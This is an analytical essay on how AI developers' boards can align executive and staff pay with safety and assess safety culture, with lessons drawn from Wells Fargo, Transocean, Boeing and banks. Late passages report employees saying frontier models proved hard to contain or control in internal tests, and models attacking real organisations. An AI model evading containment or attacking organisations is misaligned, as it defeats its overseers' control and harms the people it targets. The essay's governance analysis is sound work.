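Staff at an AI developer can also face targets that conflict with safety, such as a launch date or a revenue forecast. Tolstedt's regional managers had warned her about the January campaign, but she was reportedly "scared to death" that ending it would hurt sales for the whole year. An executive whose competitor is about to release a better model may find it just as hard to delay a launch.

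The managers who removed the 1% figure did so because they doubted the data, which is a respectable reason. Someone preparing papers for an AI developer's safety committee could remove an alarming test result for the same reason. A narrow definition of harm can also hide a problem. Until 2015, Wells Fargo's managers thought fake accounts did not harm customers, because they counted only fees and penalties as harm and did not think the accounts had caused any. An AI developer that counted only confirmed misuse of its models could reassure itself in a similar way.

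The comparison is weaker on measuring the danger, because no AI developer has a reliable figure for the risk of a catastrophe. Wells Fargo could find out whether a customer had authorised an account by asking, and it had more than a decade of cases to count before the scandal broke. The bank already had the number that Hernandez needed.

Wells Fargo's directors also had a clear standard, because opening an account without the customer's consent was illegal. Managers argued about how often it happened and what caused it, but not about whether it was acceptable. An AI developer's board often has no such standard for judging whether a model is safe enough to release.

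The harm at Wells Fargo was also mostly reversible. Although the board took more than two and a half years after the first newspaper article to end the sales goals, the bank could still close the accounts and refund most customers, though it had still misused their personal information. An AI developer could not compensate the victims of an epidemic in the same way, so its directors would need a satisfactory answer sooner.

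## Paying executives and staff for safety at AI developers

Wells Fargo's directors could have removed much of the pressure on their staff by abolishing the sales goals. Rewarding people for safety at an AI developer would be harder, because nobody can measure safety well. Anyone can see whether a model went on sale in September, but even specialists may disagree about how well the staff tested it first.

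### Why pay pulls effort away from testing

Employers often want several things from an employee but can measure only some of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of teachers. If a school pays them by their pupils' test scores, they may spend more time on the basic skills the tests cover and less on curiosity and creative thinking.

In the two economists' model, pay is a fixed sum plus a reward for measured results:

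pay = fixed sum + (rate × measured result)

People in the model do a reasonable amount of work for the fixed sum alone and are willing to divide their time as the employer asks. Once the employer rewards one task, they shift time to it from the others.

Suppose an engineer both ships models, which the board can measure, and tests them, which it cannot. The best rate of reward for shipping is then:

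rate = (S − T × d) ÷ (1 + r × v × k)

S is the value to the company of a little more shipping effort, T is the value of a little more testing effort, and d is the amount of testing that each extra unit of shipping effort displaces. The denominator reduces the reward because people dislike pay that depends on luck. In it, r is how much the engineer dislikes risk, v is how much luck affects the measured result, and k is how quickly extra effort becomes a burden.

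Suppose S is 1, each extra hour of shipping displaces half an hour of testing, and r × v × k is 0.25. If testing had no value, the best rate would be 0.8. If an hour of testing were worth as much as an hour of shipping, the best rate would be 0.4, and if it were worth twice as much, the best rate would be zero. If testing were worth even more, the formula would give a negative rate, so the company would do best to pay the engineer less for shipping more.

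Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that if the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract pays a fixed wage, even to someone who does not mind risk. Developing a frontier model is arguably such work, because releasing one without proper testing could be worse than not releasing it.

The model suggests two other ways to protect testing. A company can give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people and attach strong rewards only to the measurable ones. It can also restrict what people may do, for example by forbidding a release until the planned tests are complete. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (2018) argues that when scanners make it easy to track how fast a cashier works, the shop should put more of its effort into studying customers' feedback. An AI developer already has very good data on sales and usage, so its board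 might spend any additional monitoring money on having auditors repeat a sample of safety tests.

Directors can adopt any of these arrangements without understanding a model evaluation. But the best rate depends on T, the value of more testing, which someone has to estimate. A board that underestimates the danger will reward shipping too generously, however carefully it designs the plan.

### What equity rewards

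Frontier developers rarely pay Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage, because much of their staff's pay is in shares or rights to shares. Muppidi and Mascarenhas report in *AI Investors’ Dilution Dilemma; Dueling Open Letters for Maguire* that OpenAI's stock-based pay came to $4.4 billion in one year, more than five times the previous year's. Employees with shares gain from a successful launch even if the board removes all launch dates from their bonus plan.

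Suppose an executive holds $100 million of shares in a company worth $100 billion. A release would raise the company's value by 20% but has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that would wipe out the company and cost outsiders $2 trillion.

| | Release goes well (98%) | Disaster (2%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | +$20 million | −$100 million | +$17.6 million |
| All shareholders | +$20 billion | −$100 billion | +$17.6 billion |
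| Outsiders | $0 | −$2 trillion | −$40 billion |

The executive and the other shareholders all want the release, although it makes the world as a whole $22.4 billion worse off on average. Shareholders would gain on average from any release with less than about a 17% chance of disaster, but once outsiders' losses are counted, the release is worthwhile only if the chance is below about 0.9%. Between those two thresholds, an executive can serve shareholders while imposing a larger expected loss on everyone else.

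The example leaves out what the public gains from a useful model, such as new medicines. On these figures, the release would be worth the risk if its success brought outsiders more than about $23 billion in benefits. But the executive's shares give them no reason to find out whether the benefits are that large.

Paying executives in equity did not protect banks in the financial crisis, though advisers often recommend it because it aligns managers with shareholders. The economists Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives' incentives were more closely aligned with shareholders' interests, and some evidence that they did worse. Most of these chief executives did not sell their shares in time and lost a great deal of money, so they had probably misjudged the risk, and equity does not correct an honest mistake of that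 kind.

A stock market listing can add a shorter-term pressure to meet analysts' profit forecasts. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found that US companies that met or only just beat these forecasts had higher rates of workplace injury than companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Managers close to the target may have pushed staff harder or spent less on safety. Anthropic has had such forecasts to meet since November 2026.

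### Safety measures in bonuses

The most common remedy is to make part of the annual bonus depend on a safety score. Mining and oil companies have done this for decades, usually by counting injuries.

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 and killed 11 people, nine of them its own employees. A quarter of its executives' cash bonus depended on safety, which the company measured by how often accidents happened and how serious they might have been. By those measures, 2010 was the best year for safety in Transocean's history, and the company told its shareholders so and paid its executives safety bonuses. After a public outcry, the executives gave those bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

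Transocean had counted injuries accurately, but a falling injury rate mostly reflects fewer slips, falls and crushed fingers, and gives little information about the rare failures that destroy a rig. In 2007, after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery had killed 15 people, an independent panel criticised BP's managers for likewise taking an improving injury record as a sign that the plant itself was safe.

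Tying pay to injury rates also gives people a reason to hide injuries. Massey Energy, a coal company, based part of its chief executive's bonus on the rate of injuries that kept miners off work. In April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 men. The US mine safety regulator then audited the mine's records and found twice as many accidents in 2009 as the mine had reported. Massey had other reasons to hide accidents, including fines, so the bonus may not have been the cause. But the problem extends beyond Massey. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed occupational health practitioners in 2009, more than a third said they had been pressured to give workers too little treatment, which can keep an injury out of the official record.

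There is better evidence where outsiders can measure the result. Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor studied large US companies that added social and environmental goals to executives' pay, and found that the companies later reduced their emissions. A board can count emissions, but at an AI developer the figures that are easiest to count are also easy to distort. A bonus for a higher refusal rate would encourage staff to train a model on requests like those in the test. A bonus for finding no dangerous capabilities would be worse, because the surest way to earn it is to run weak tests.

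Among large AI developers, Microsoft comes closest to linking pay to safety, but the link covers the security of its products and networks, not the dangers of its models. A US government review had criticised the company's security culture after Chinese hackers read officials' emails. In January 2024 Russian hackers broke into Microsoft's own email. The board's pay committee then added cybersecurity to executives' performance categories for the 2025 financial year, Quartz reported. Microsoft's president told Congress that a third of the individual part of each senior executive's bonus would depend on cybersecurity.

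The amounts tied to security were small. According to Fintool, which compiles data from company filings, 70% of chief executive Satya Nadella's 2025 cash bonus depended on financial results and 30% on operational goals that included security. The bonus was $9.6 million. If security counted for a third of the operational part and he scored as well on it as on the other operational goals, he received about $1.1 million for it. That would be little more than 1% of his total pay that year, which Windows Central put at $96.5 million. His stock awards depended on the growth of businesses such as cloud services and Xbox.

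Microsoft's pay committee gave Nadella about one and a half times the target for the operational goals. In July 2025, weeks after the financial year ended, hackers used flaws in the company's SharePoint software to enter hundreds of organisations, including the US agency that looks after nuclear weapons. One attack doesn't prove that the score was wrong, since security may have been improving from a poor start. But directors who set such a score have to judge the company's security, and a generalist cannot easily do that without relying on the executives whose pay depends on it.

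The bonus may still have had some value as a signal to employees, who notice what their managers' managers are paid for. At about the same time, Microsoft told all its employees that security would count in their performance reviews. The effect of such a signal is harder to measure than an injury rate, but it may matter more.

### Safety as a condition for any bonus

A board can also refuse to pay any bonus unless the company meets a safety condition. This stops executives from offsetting poor safety with excellent sales, as they can when safety is a small part of their score. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, BP made safety the only basis for employees' performance bonuses in the last quarter of 2010. The mining company BHP paid its chief executive, Andrew Mackenzie, no annual bonus for the year in which a dam it jointly owned in Brazil burst and killed 19 people. BHP also lost $6.4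 billion that year, so his bonus would probably have been small anyway.

An all-or-nothing condition on bonuses makes hiding bad news more tempting, because a single report could cost hundreds of colleagues their bonus. And if a serious incident in February cancels the year's bonuses, the plan gives staff no further reason to be careful until the next January.

Both problems are smaller if bonuses depend on what people did rather than on what happened. An AI developer's board could pay launch bonuses only if staff completed the planned tests, recorded every objection and reported incidents within the required time. Reporting an incident would then protect the bonus. Internal auditors could check all of this, and the directors could understand the findings without technical knowledge. But executives might agree to an easy test plan to be sure of completing it, and the board would need specialists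 to judge whether the plan was demanding enough.

### Paying later and taking pay back

An executive receives a deferred bonus only after some years, when the results of a decision may be clearer. Banks widely adopted deferral after the financial crisis, partly because some executives had taken out so much money before it. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that between 2000 and 2008, the year both banks collapsed, the top five executives at Bear Stearns together received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion.

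British regulators later required banks to defer, for at least three years, at least 40% of the variable pay of staff who take significant risks. From 2015 they also required banks to be able to claw back such pay for seven years after awarding it. The longest deferrals, for the most senior bankers, lasted seven years until regulators shortened them to four in 2025.

Deferral works best when an executive might otherwise sell before a danger becomes visible. If the executive in the earlier example could sell every share right after the release, before any disaster, they would gain $20 million and risk nothing. If they had to wait, their expected gain would be $17.6 million, so they would still want the release. Deferral makes executives bear the same losses as long-term shareholders, but it doesn't make them bear losses that fall on the public.

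A clawback takes back money the company has already paid, as Wells Fargo's board did after the scandal there. Since 2023, US stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover bonuses that executives received because of misstated accounts. Those rules would not apply to a release based on a faulty biology test, so an AI developer's board would have to write its own.

Evidence from accounting suggests that clawbacks can lead companies to replace one kind of manipulation with another. Lilian Chan and her colleagues compared companies that adopted clawbacks voluntarily with similar companies that did not. The adopters manipulated their accounting figures less, but compensated by changing real business decisions, such as when to spend money, to make profits look better. The total amount of manipulation stayed about the same. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this, because the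 clawback penalised only one of the two ways to reach the target.

Clawbacks are also limited by how much an executive has. The executive in the example owns $100 million, but a disaster would have to cost them $2.1 billion for them to refuse the release at the same level of risk as someone who counted everyone's losses.

### Paying executives like lenders

A company can reduce what executives gain from taking risks instead of increasing what they lose. Lenders receive a fixed amount if the company survives and may lose everything if it fails, so they care far more about avoiding collapse than about growth. Some forms of pay, such as pensions and deferred sums that depend on the company staying solvent, put executives in a similar position. Economists call this kind of pay inside debt.

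Suppose the executive in the example held $95 million in this form and only $5 million in shares. A successful release would earn them $1 million, while a disaster would still cost them $100 million. They would refuse any release with more than about a 1% chance of disaster, close to the 0.9% at which the release stops being worthwhile for everyone.

The evidence from banks is encouraging but limited. Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal found that US banks whose chief executives held more inside debt relative to equity in 2006 had a lower risk of default and performed better during the financial crisis. Cautious executives may have chosen both safer banks and safer forms of pay, so pay may not explain the whole difference. Credit Suisse paid part of its bonuses in claims that would become worthless if the bank got into serious trouble, but it still collapsed in 2023.

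The right mixture also depends on how much a disaster would cost outsiders, which directors cannot learn from a pay consultant. If the disaster in the example would cost outsiders $200 billion instead of $2 trillion, the release would be worthwhile up to a 6% chance of disaster, and the executive should hold about $33 million in shares, not $5 million. Debt-like pay works only if the disaster ruins the company, and a model could cause enormous harm in another country while its developer kept paying pensions.

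### Cash for the people who judge the risk

An AI developer can apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate jobs by paying the people who evaluate risk a good salary and no equity. A researcher with $3 million in shares may lose much of their value by reporting that a model is too dangerous to release. This could affect which ambiguous results the researcher examines again, though most people like to think it wouldn't influence them. Equity can also give the company power over researchers later, as it did through OpenAI's exit agreements.

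Paying evaluators in cash instead of equity would have a modest cost. A developer with 100 evaluators who each received $500,000 a year in equity would need $50 million a year in cash to replace it. This change would apply only to new grants, so the company would also have to buy the shares evaluators already held at a fixed price, or let them exchange those shares for a broad investment fund.

There are serious objections to putting evaluators on a separate pay scale. A warning is more persuasive when the person giving it will lose money by doing so. Colleagues might also come to see the evaluators as outsiders and pay less attention to them. Neither objection should matter much in a company that follows its own rules, because the test result would decide what happens, not the researcher's sacrifice. Both matter more in a company that looks for reasons to ignore bad news, but a better pay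 scale alone would not fix that problem.

A larger difficulty is that the evaluators do not make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer do, and the chief executive is one of the company's largest individual shareholders. Paying evaluators in cash would make the evidence he receives more trustworthy but would not change his own incentives. In Anthropic's governance structure, only the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake, already meet the standard that advocates of cash pay have in mind.

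### What AI developers disclose about pay

Anthropic's prospectus gave outsiders their first detailed view of how a leading frontier developer pays its executives. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company pays all seven co-founders equally. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each receive a salary of $1.4 million, roughly double what they earned before July. In February 2026, each also received about 1.4 million stock options and 2.4 million restricted stock units (promises of shares), followed by another 537,000 units in July. The units turn into shares quarterly over several years, as long as the Amodeis stay with the company.

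The Reuters story *Exclusive-Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*, published by KSL, likewise describes two conditions on this year's awards: staying at Anthropic and the stock market listing. Neither account mentions a safety condition. Anthropic amended the prospectus on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes new financial results and new safety warnings but no change to executives' pay. No safety-linked pay has come to light at Anthropic.

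This arrangement has a reasonable defence. Holmstrom and Milgrom would prefer no safety bonus to a badly measured one, and equal pay gives no founder a personal reason to hurry a particular product. Annual bonuses would also make little difference to people this wealthy. Gerut puts each founder's stake at between $21 billion and $30 billion, depending on the company's value. If a delay reduced a $25 billion stake by 5%, the founder would lose $1.25 billion on paper. A safety bonus equal to a full year's salary would offset about 0.1% of that loss.

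The founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity, but the pledges are not legally binding. Someone who means to give the money away has less to gain personally from a risky release. But a founder who kept 20% of a $25 billion stake would still have $5 billion, and could sincerely believe that a higher share price would let the charities do more good.

The founders hold a majority of the general votes, so they can also decide any shareholder vote on their own pay. Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a controlled company, which exempts it from the usual rule that only independent directors set executives' pay. The trust's directors, who are a majority of the board, could still attach a safety condition to the next awards.

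OpenAI is not publicly traded, so it does not have to publish a similar account. Sam Altman received no shares when the company restructured in October 2025, but this has not obviously made OpenAI slower to release models than its rivals. Executives also want to win, to be first and to be proved right, and a pay committee has little control over those motives.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, shows that a board can tie pay to unusual goals. Before the company's listing in June 2026, Elon Musk received awards that depend on its market value and on either a human colony on Mars or data centres in space. The Mars condition requires a million people, according to KSL. A board that can set such conditions could presumably also define an adequate safety test.

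The pay consultancy Pearl Meyer reviewed about 2,500 reports that US public companies sent their shareholders in 2026. Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans* reports that 58 of them, or 2%, included AI in executives' incentives. Most of these rewarded adoption, new skills or changes to the business, and only about seven used a specific AI measure. One industrial company replaced an environmental, social and governance goal in its annual bonus with an AI adoption goal worth about 5%.

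A few plans included AI governance, such as setting guidelines or managing risks, usually as part of an executive's personal goals. The survey covers mainly companies that use AI, not those that build it, so it is weak evidence about frontier developers. But it suggests that pay committees choose goals they can count. Haggerty warns that measuring deployment may reward a company for installing tools that hardly anyone uses.

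The software company Salesforce has gone further than most in tying pay to AI. According to Corporate Board Member's *The AI Compensation Challenge*, half of a new stock option award depends on recurring revenue from its AI and data products, and the other half on how many tasks its AI agents complete for customers. Completed tasks are a better sign of use than signed contracts. But the count rises whether or not anyone checks that the agents worked safely, so the people who run the product have a reason to give the agents more freedom.

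### Paying for a delay

Sharma, who advises on AI standards, proposed in October 2026 that boards test whether the company would be able to act carefully by asking who has the authority to pause a release, whether the company has the money to sustain the pause, and what happens to people who bypass the rules.

Sharma wants companies to write down what evidence triggers a pause, what has to change before work resumes, and who may override the pause. Anthropic has one rule of this kind, which requires both the board and the trust to explicitly approve the risk report if the company wants to go ahead largely because other companies' models already create the same danger. Outside investors would struggle to make the trust do its job, because they can enforce its terms in court only if they have held 10% of the relevant voting power for at least a year and keep that stake throughout the case.

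For the second part of the test, the finance chief's estimate of the cost of a 90-day delay should also cover computing bills, profit forecasts and pay. Sharma chose 90 days as a stress test, not as the right length for a pause. He writes that a board "has already tilted the decision" if it has paid for faster growth but set nothing aside for a delay.

Anthropic's published figures allow a rough estimate of what a 90-day delay would cost it. Rijo reports revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, $5.4 billion more than in the second. Existing models would keep earning money during a delay, so a reasonable pessimistic assumption is that the company would lose one quarter's growth, or about $5.4 billion. That is about 4% of its cash, which Mowshowitz puts at about $131 billion. If every customer stopped paying for 90 days, Anthropic would still have to cover about $15.5 billion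 in operating costs, or about 12% of its cash. That figure excludes spending on new equipment and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

A single 90-day delay would therefore not threaten the company's survival. Long or repeated delays might, because Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing. That averages about $45 billion a year, which the company can presumably afford only if it keeps growing. In the third quarter it also spent $5 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost considerably more than long-term ones but are easier to drop. Directors could regard part of that extra cost as paying for the ability to stop.

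They will soon have better figures than these. Anthropic's board can ask what each month of the release pause announced on 30 November has cost and, though this is easy to overlook, who has lost pay because of it. If a sales team's bonus depends on a launch in December, the team loses money when the safety team's request for more tests delays that launch. The board can prevent this by agreeing in advance that any target tied to a launch moves back by the length of a safety delay. This requires no technical judgement and costs very little, although it cannot protect anyone from a fall in the share price.

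The last part of Sharma's test covers what happens when someone overrides a safeguard without permission. He wants the responsible board committee to be told promptly, the problem to be corrected according to a plan, and the person to face clear consequences. Directors could write these consequences, such as the loss of unvested shares, into executives' contracts. They could then enforce the contracts without deciding whether the model was dangerous.

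The penalty should not apply to people who followed the rules but misjudged a difficult test. If evaluators could lose their shares for an overly optimistic judgment, they would have a strong reason not to mention that they had later changed their minds.

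## How a board can assess safety culture

A pay plan can get staff to finish every planned test, but it can't make them care whether the tests were hard enough. Whether they care depends on the company's safety culture, the shared habits and beliefs that determine how people treat safety when it conflicts with other goals. Advocates of process oversight want directors to supervise this culture, so directors need a way to assess it.

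### Culture, climate and compliance

The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in 1986, in a report on the Chernobyl disaster. The phrase spread before anyone had settled what it meant, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that ensure safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The group wanted people to have a questioning attitude, guard against complacency, and feel personally accountable. US nuclear operators now use a list of ten traits, which also includes respect between colleagues and freedom to raise concerns without fear.

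A company can comply with every rule and still have a poor safety culture. The IAEA group warned that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. At an AI developer, an evaluator can comply by running every test the safety framework requires. In a good culture, the evaluator also repeats a test if the result looks suspiciously reassuring, even when no rule requires it, and colleagues don't resent the delay.

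A mission statement is weak evidence of safety culture, since it records only what the company wants people to believe about it. nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes the psychologist Edgar Schein, who advised looking for conflicts between what an organisation's leaders say and what its people do, and then asking what causes them.

Safety climate is what employees think of their company's safety policies and practices at a particular time, and researchers usually measure it with a survey. Climate can differ from culture even when everyone answers honestly. For example, staff who have never had to delay a profitable launch may sincerely report that safety comes first.

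### Methods open to a board

Directors can choose from several methods, and none of them is hard to understand.

| Method | What it can detect | How people can game it | Technical knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous survey | Teams that distrust management or fear speaking up | Managers hint at the right answers, or ask only easy questions | Little |
| Interviews by outsiders | The reasons behind survey answers, and rules that people ignore | The company picks or coaches the interviewees | Some, to follow up on details |
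| Exit interviews | Complaints that people kept quiet about while employed | The company pays for silence, or softens the notes | Little |
| Unescorted visits | Overwork, shortcuts and confusion about who decides | Staff hear of the visit and prepare for it | Some, because most of the work is on screens |
| Review of decisions in which safety cost money | Whether the company gives anything up for safety | Managers choose flattering examples | A good deal, when the evidence was ambiguous |
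| Comparison of executives' and junior staff's answers | How much bad news executives fail to hear or believe | Executives learn to give modest answers | Little |

Survey averages can hide problems in the teams that matter most for safety. Suppose 85% of the answers at a company with 2,000 employees are favourable. If the 40 people who test its models for dangerous abilities all switched to unfavourable answers, the company's score would fall by at most two percentage points. Directors should therefore see results for each team that is large enough to protect people's anonymity. They should also ask employees about events rather than opinions. "Have you kept a safety concern to yourself in the past six months?" is a better question than "Does the company value safety?" because it is harder to answer by repeating the company's official position.

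Interviews can reveal problems that a survey misses. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) describes a 2010 assessment of Norway's national rail administration in which the questionnaires and the interviews gave different results. Rolfsen concluded that questionnaires alone were insufficient. A follow-up the next year found that the administration had worked hard to fix its problems, but that its efforts showed much the same organisational weaknesses they were meant to correct.

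A director visiting an AI developer would learn more by sitting with an evaluator for a day in the week before a launch, or by attending the meeting where staff decide which tests to drop, than from a walk through the office, which would reveal little.

When reviewing past decisions, directors should choose the cases themselves. They could ask for every occasion in the past year when a safety measure would have delayed a release by more than a week, then look at what the company did. Actions that cost money are better evidence of culture than what people say in interviews. Anthropic's decision to pause the general release of new advanced models is an example, though directors would still want to know how long managers resisted it and who persuaded them.

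Asking executives and junior staff the same question is probably the easiest method. If 95% of executives believe that a bad test result would delay a launch, and only 55% of evaluators agree, the directors have found an important disagreement without examining any tests. They still have to find out who is right, perhaps by checking whether the last few bad results delayed a launch.

### Whether assessments predict accidents

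Researchers have compared survey scores with accident records many times, mostly in industries such as manufacturing, construction and health care. They usually report the relationship as a correlation between −1 and 1, where zero means no relationship and a negative number means that a better safety climate goes with fewer injuries.

Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) combined the results of many such studies. Individual employees' views of the safety climate correlated only weakly with accidents or injuries (−0.14, across 27 studies). The correlation was stronger when researchers compared whole groups of workers (−0.39, across 13 studies). This is another reason to look at teams, since a team's shared view is more informative than one person's.

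But in many of these studies the injuries came before the survey, so the accidents may have shaped the answers. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, measured the two directions separately. A group's safety climate predicted its later injuries with a correlation of −0.24. Injuries predicted the later safety climate slightly better, at −0.29, so employees evidently learn from accidents how safe their workplace is.

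A correlation of −0.24 is useful but modest. On the usual statistical assumptions, about 42% of teams with a better-than-typical climate would still go on to have more injuries than the typical team, compared with 58% of those with a worse climate. The correlation varied a lot between studies and weakened as the period after the survey grew longer. The most dependable predictor Beus and colleagues found was whether employees believed managers were committed to safety, with a correlation of −0.30.

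These figures could understate the true relationship. Beus and colleagues cite an audit suggesting that employees may fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries. If people hide more injuries in workplaces with a poor safety climate, those workplaces look safer than they are. But *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) concluded that the path from climate through behaviour to accidents "is not as clear cut as commonly assumed".

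The bigger problem for an AI developer is that these studies mostly count ordinary injuries. When Beus and colleagues included minor injuries, the correlation between safety climate and later injuries was −0.24, before adjusting for imperfect surveys. When they counted only injuries serious enough that US employers must report them, it was −0.08. The lower figure comes from only two small studies, so the difference may be due to chance. But these results give no reason to expect that a climate survey would predict a catastrophe.

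Case studies of serious incidents also suggest that assessments can miss important problems. Antonsen's *Assessing Safety Culture* compared a 2003 survey of workers on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, with two investigations of a gas blowout there in 2004. The survey had given a favourable picture of the platform's culture, but the investigators found serious failures to assess risks and follow procedures. Similarly, assessors rated a helicopter squadron as very mature at balancing safety against its mission shortly before one of its helicopters struck its rotor while taxiing. Accident investigators named the way the squadron handled that balance as one of the causes.

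These examples exaggerate how often assessments fail, because people rarely write case studies about platforms that scored well and then had an uneventful year. But even a good assessment would be a poor predictor of very rare events. Suppose that one company in 1,000 will have a disaster next year, and that an assessment gives a bad result to 80% of the companies heading for disaster and 20% of the others. About 200 of every 1,000 companies would get a bad result, and on average fewer than one of them would have a disaster. A bad result would raise a company's chance of disaster from 0.1% to about 0.4%, and a good one would lower it to about 0.025%.

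A safety culture assessment is still worth having if the disaster it might warn of would kill thousands of people. The US National Academies recommend that offshore oil companies assess their safety cultures regularly, and think the results are promising as early warnings. A board can use an assessment to decide where to look next, but a good score is not a reason to approve a release.

### The 2024 review of Boeing

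After the two 737 MAX crashes, the US Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel, which included specialists from NASA and the aviation regulator, the FAA, worked from March 2023 to February 2024. According to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, its members read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions. They also held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff, each lasting at least an hour. Interviewees ranged from production workers to a member of Boeing's board.

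Boeing had a board committee for safety, a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up, and safety management procedures that matched international standards, but the panel observed a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees. Many employees did not know about the company's safety culture programme or what it was for. They doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to report concerns to their managers, but the panel could not verify that anyone recorded and resolved those concerns systematically. A manager who decided an employee's pay might also investigate that employee's complaint.

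Small observations provided some of the best evidence about Boeing's safety culture. Boeing encouraged its staff to "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel saw it pay little or no attention to seeking or listening. Panel members gave Boeing many chances to learn from their experience of other safety programmes, but Boeing's people asked them very few questions. The company counted how many employees had completed safety training but did not measure whether they had become competent. In 2023 it replaced "we make safety our top priority" in its safety policy with "safety is our foundation". The change may have meant nothing, but a director who noticed it could have asked whether something else was now the top priority.

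A director could have discovered much of this without knowing how an aircraft works, for example by asking ten mechanics whether they trusted Speak Up. Other findings needed specialists, because a generalist might have read Boeing's organisation charts without realising what the company had lost. The panel reported that Boeing's human factors work, the study of how people such as pilots use equipment, had once been the best in the industry but had lost influence after years of reorganisation and downsizing. The panel also worried that the engineers who check designs on the FAA's behalf were becoming less experienced.

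The review also had weaknesses. Boeing handled the logistics of the interviews, and some employees said company lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel did not publish how many people held each view, so readers cannot tell whether "many employees" means a third of them or nearly all. The review also did not predict an accident. The door plug blew off a 737 MAX in January 2024, the month before the panel finished. The panel probably gathered most of its evidence before the blowout, but it already knew of Boeing's quality problems when it wrote its conclusions.

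The review is stronger evidence that a board can discuss safety regularly and still miss problems. Boeing's directors were discussing safety at every meeting by then, which later helped them defeat a shareholder lawsuit, but many of the people building the aircraft could not explain the programme meant to make the aircraft safer.

The panel recommended that Boeing use professional outside assessors as well as its own staff. It also wanted the company to survey employees periodically, report the results quickly to senior managers, and track every correction to completion. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

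### What employees of AI developers reportedly believe

Anthropic and OpenAI may have a gap like Boeing's. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

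Several employees also told Mills that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared they would put profits first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It also said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

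Two dozen sources cannot show how common a belief is at the two companies, which employ thousands of people, and worried people are more likely to talk to a journalist. The sources were also anonymous, and some may not have worked for either company. But so many people describing similar problems would be hard to dismiss as a few disgruntled employees.

A board should separate what these employees believe about the models from what they believe about the executives. If evaluators think a model is too dangerous to release and the company withholds it for that reason, the culture is working well. The claim that executives are out of touch is more worrying because it suggests that the evaluators' views might not affect the decision. That claim is also much easier for a generalist to check. Within a week, Anthropic's directors could ask everyone who trains or tests models whether the strongest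 one could be released safely, ask the executives to guess the result, and compare the two.

Public letters are a different kind of evidence because most signers give their names. In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to the company's mission. Some knew from the inside how OpenAI made decisions, but they had all left, and their brief addressed who should control the company rather than how carefully it tested its models. In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The letter showed that many current employees were willing to take a public position on their employers' behavior, but it revealed little about what happens when an evaluator wants to delay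 a launch.

A resignation can be persuasive evidence about safety culture because the person gives up a job, but its value depends on how much detail they give. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In a public letter he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not describe a particular decision. Outsiders can conclude little from that, but Anthropic's directors could have asked him for examples.

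Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, was more specific when she resigned the following month. She objected that OpenAI had announced an agreement with the Pentagon before defining adequate safeguards. Her complaint was about the order of events, so the company's directors could investigate it by reading dated documents, without knowing anything about robots or language models.

### Companies founded on safety

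A company founded to make AI safe may be unusually slow to see its own lapses. Its employees know that they and their colleagues care about safety, so they may assume that a shortcut has a good reason. The IAEA group predicted that, even in ordinary nuclear plants, everyone who read its description of a good safety culture would say, "But this is what we do already". Caroline Pike, an IAEA adviser, said in World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* that culture often affects people's behaviour "unconsciously", which would make problems with it hard to notice from inside.

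Anthropic's record partly supports this objection. Its reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, and in July 2026 the company described its models' attacks on real organisations more favourably than the evidence justified. But outsiders know about both mistakes because Anthropic investigated and published them. A company that cared less might have found neither mistake, and would now appear to have a better record.

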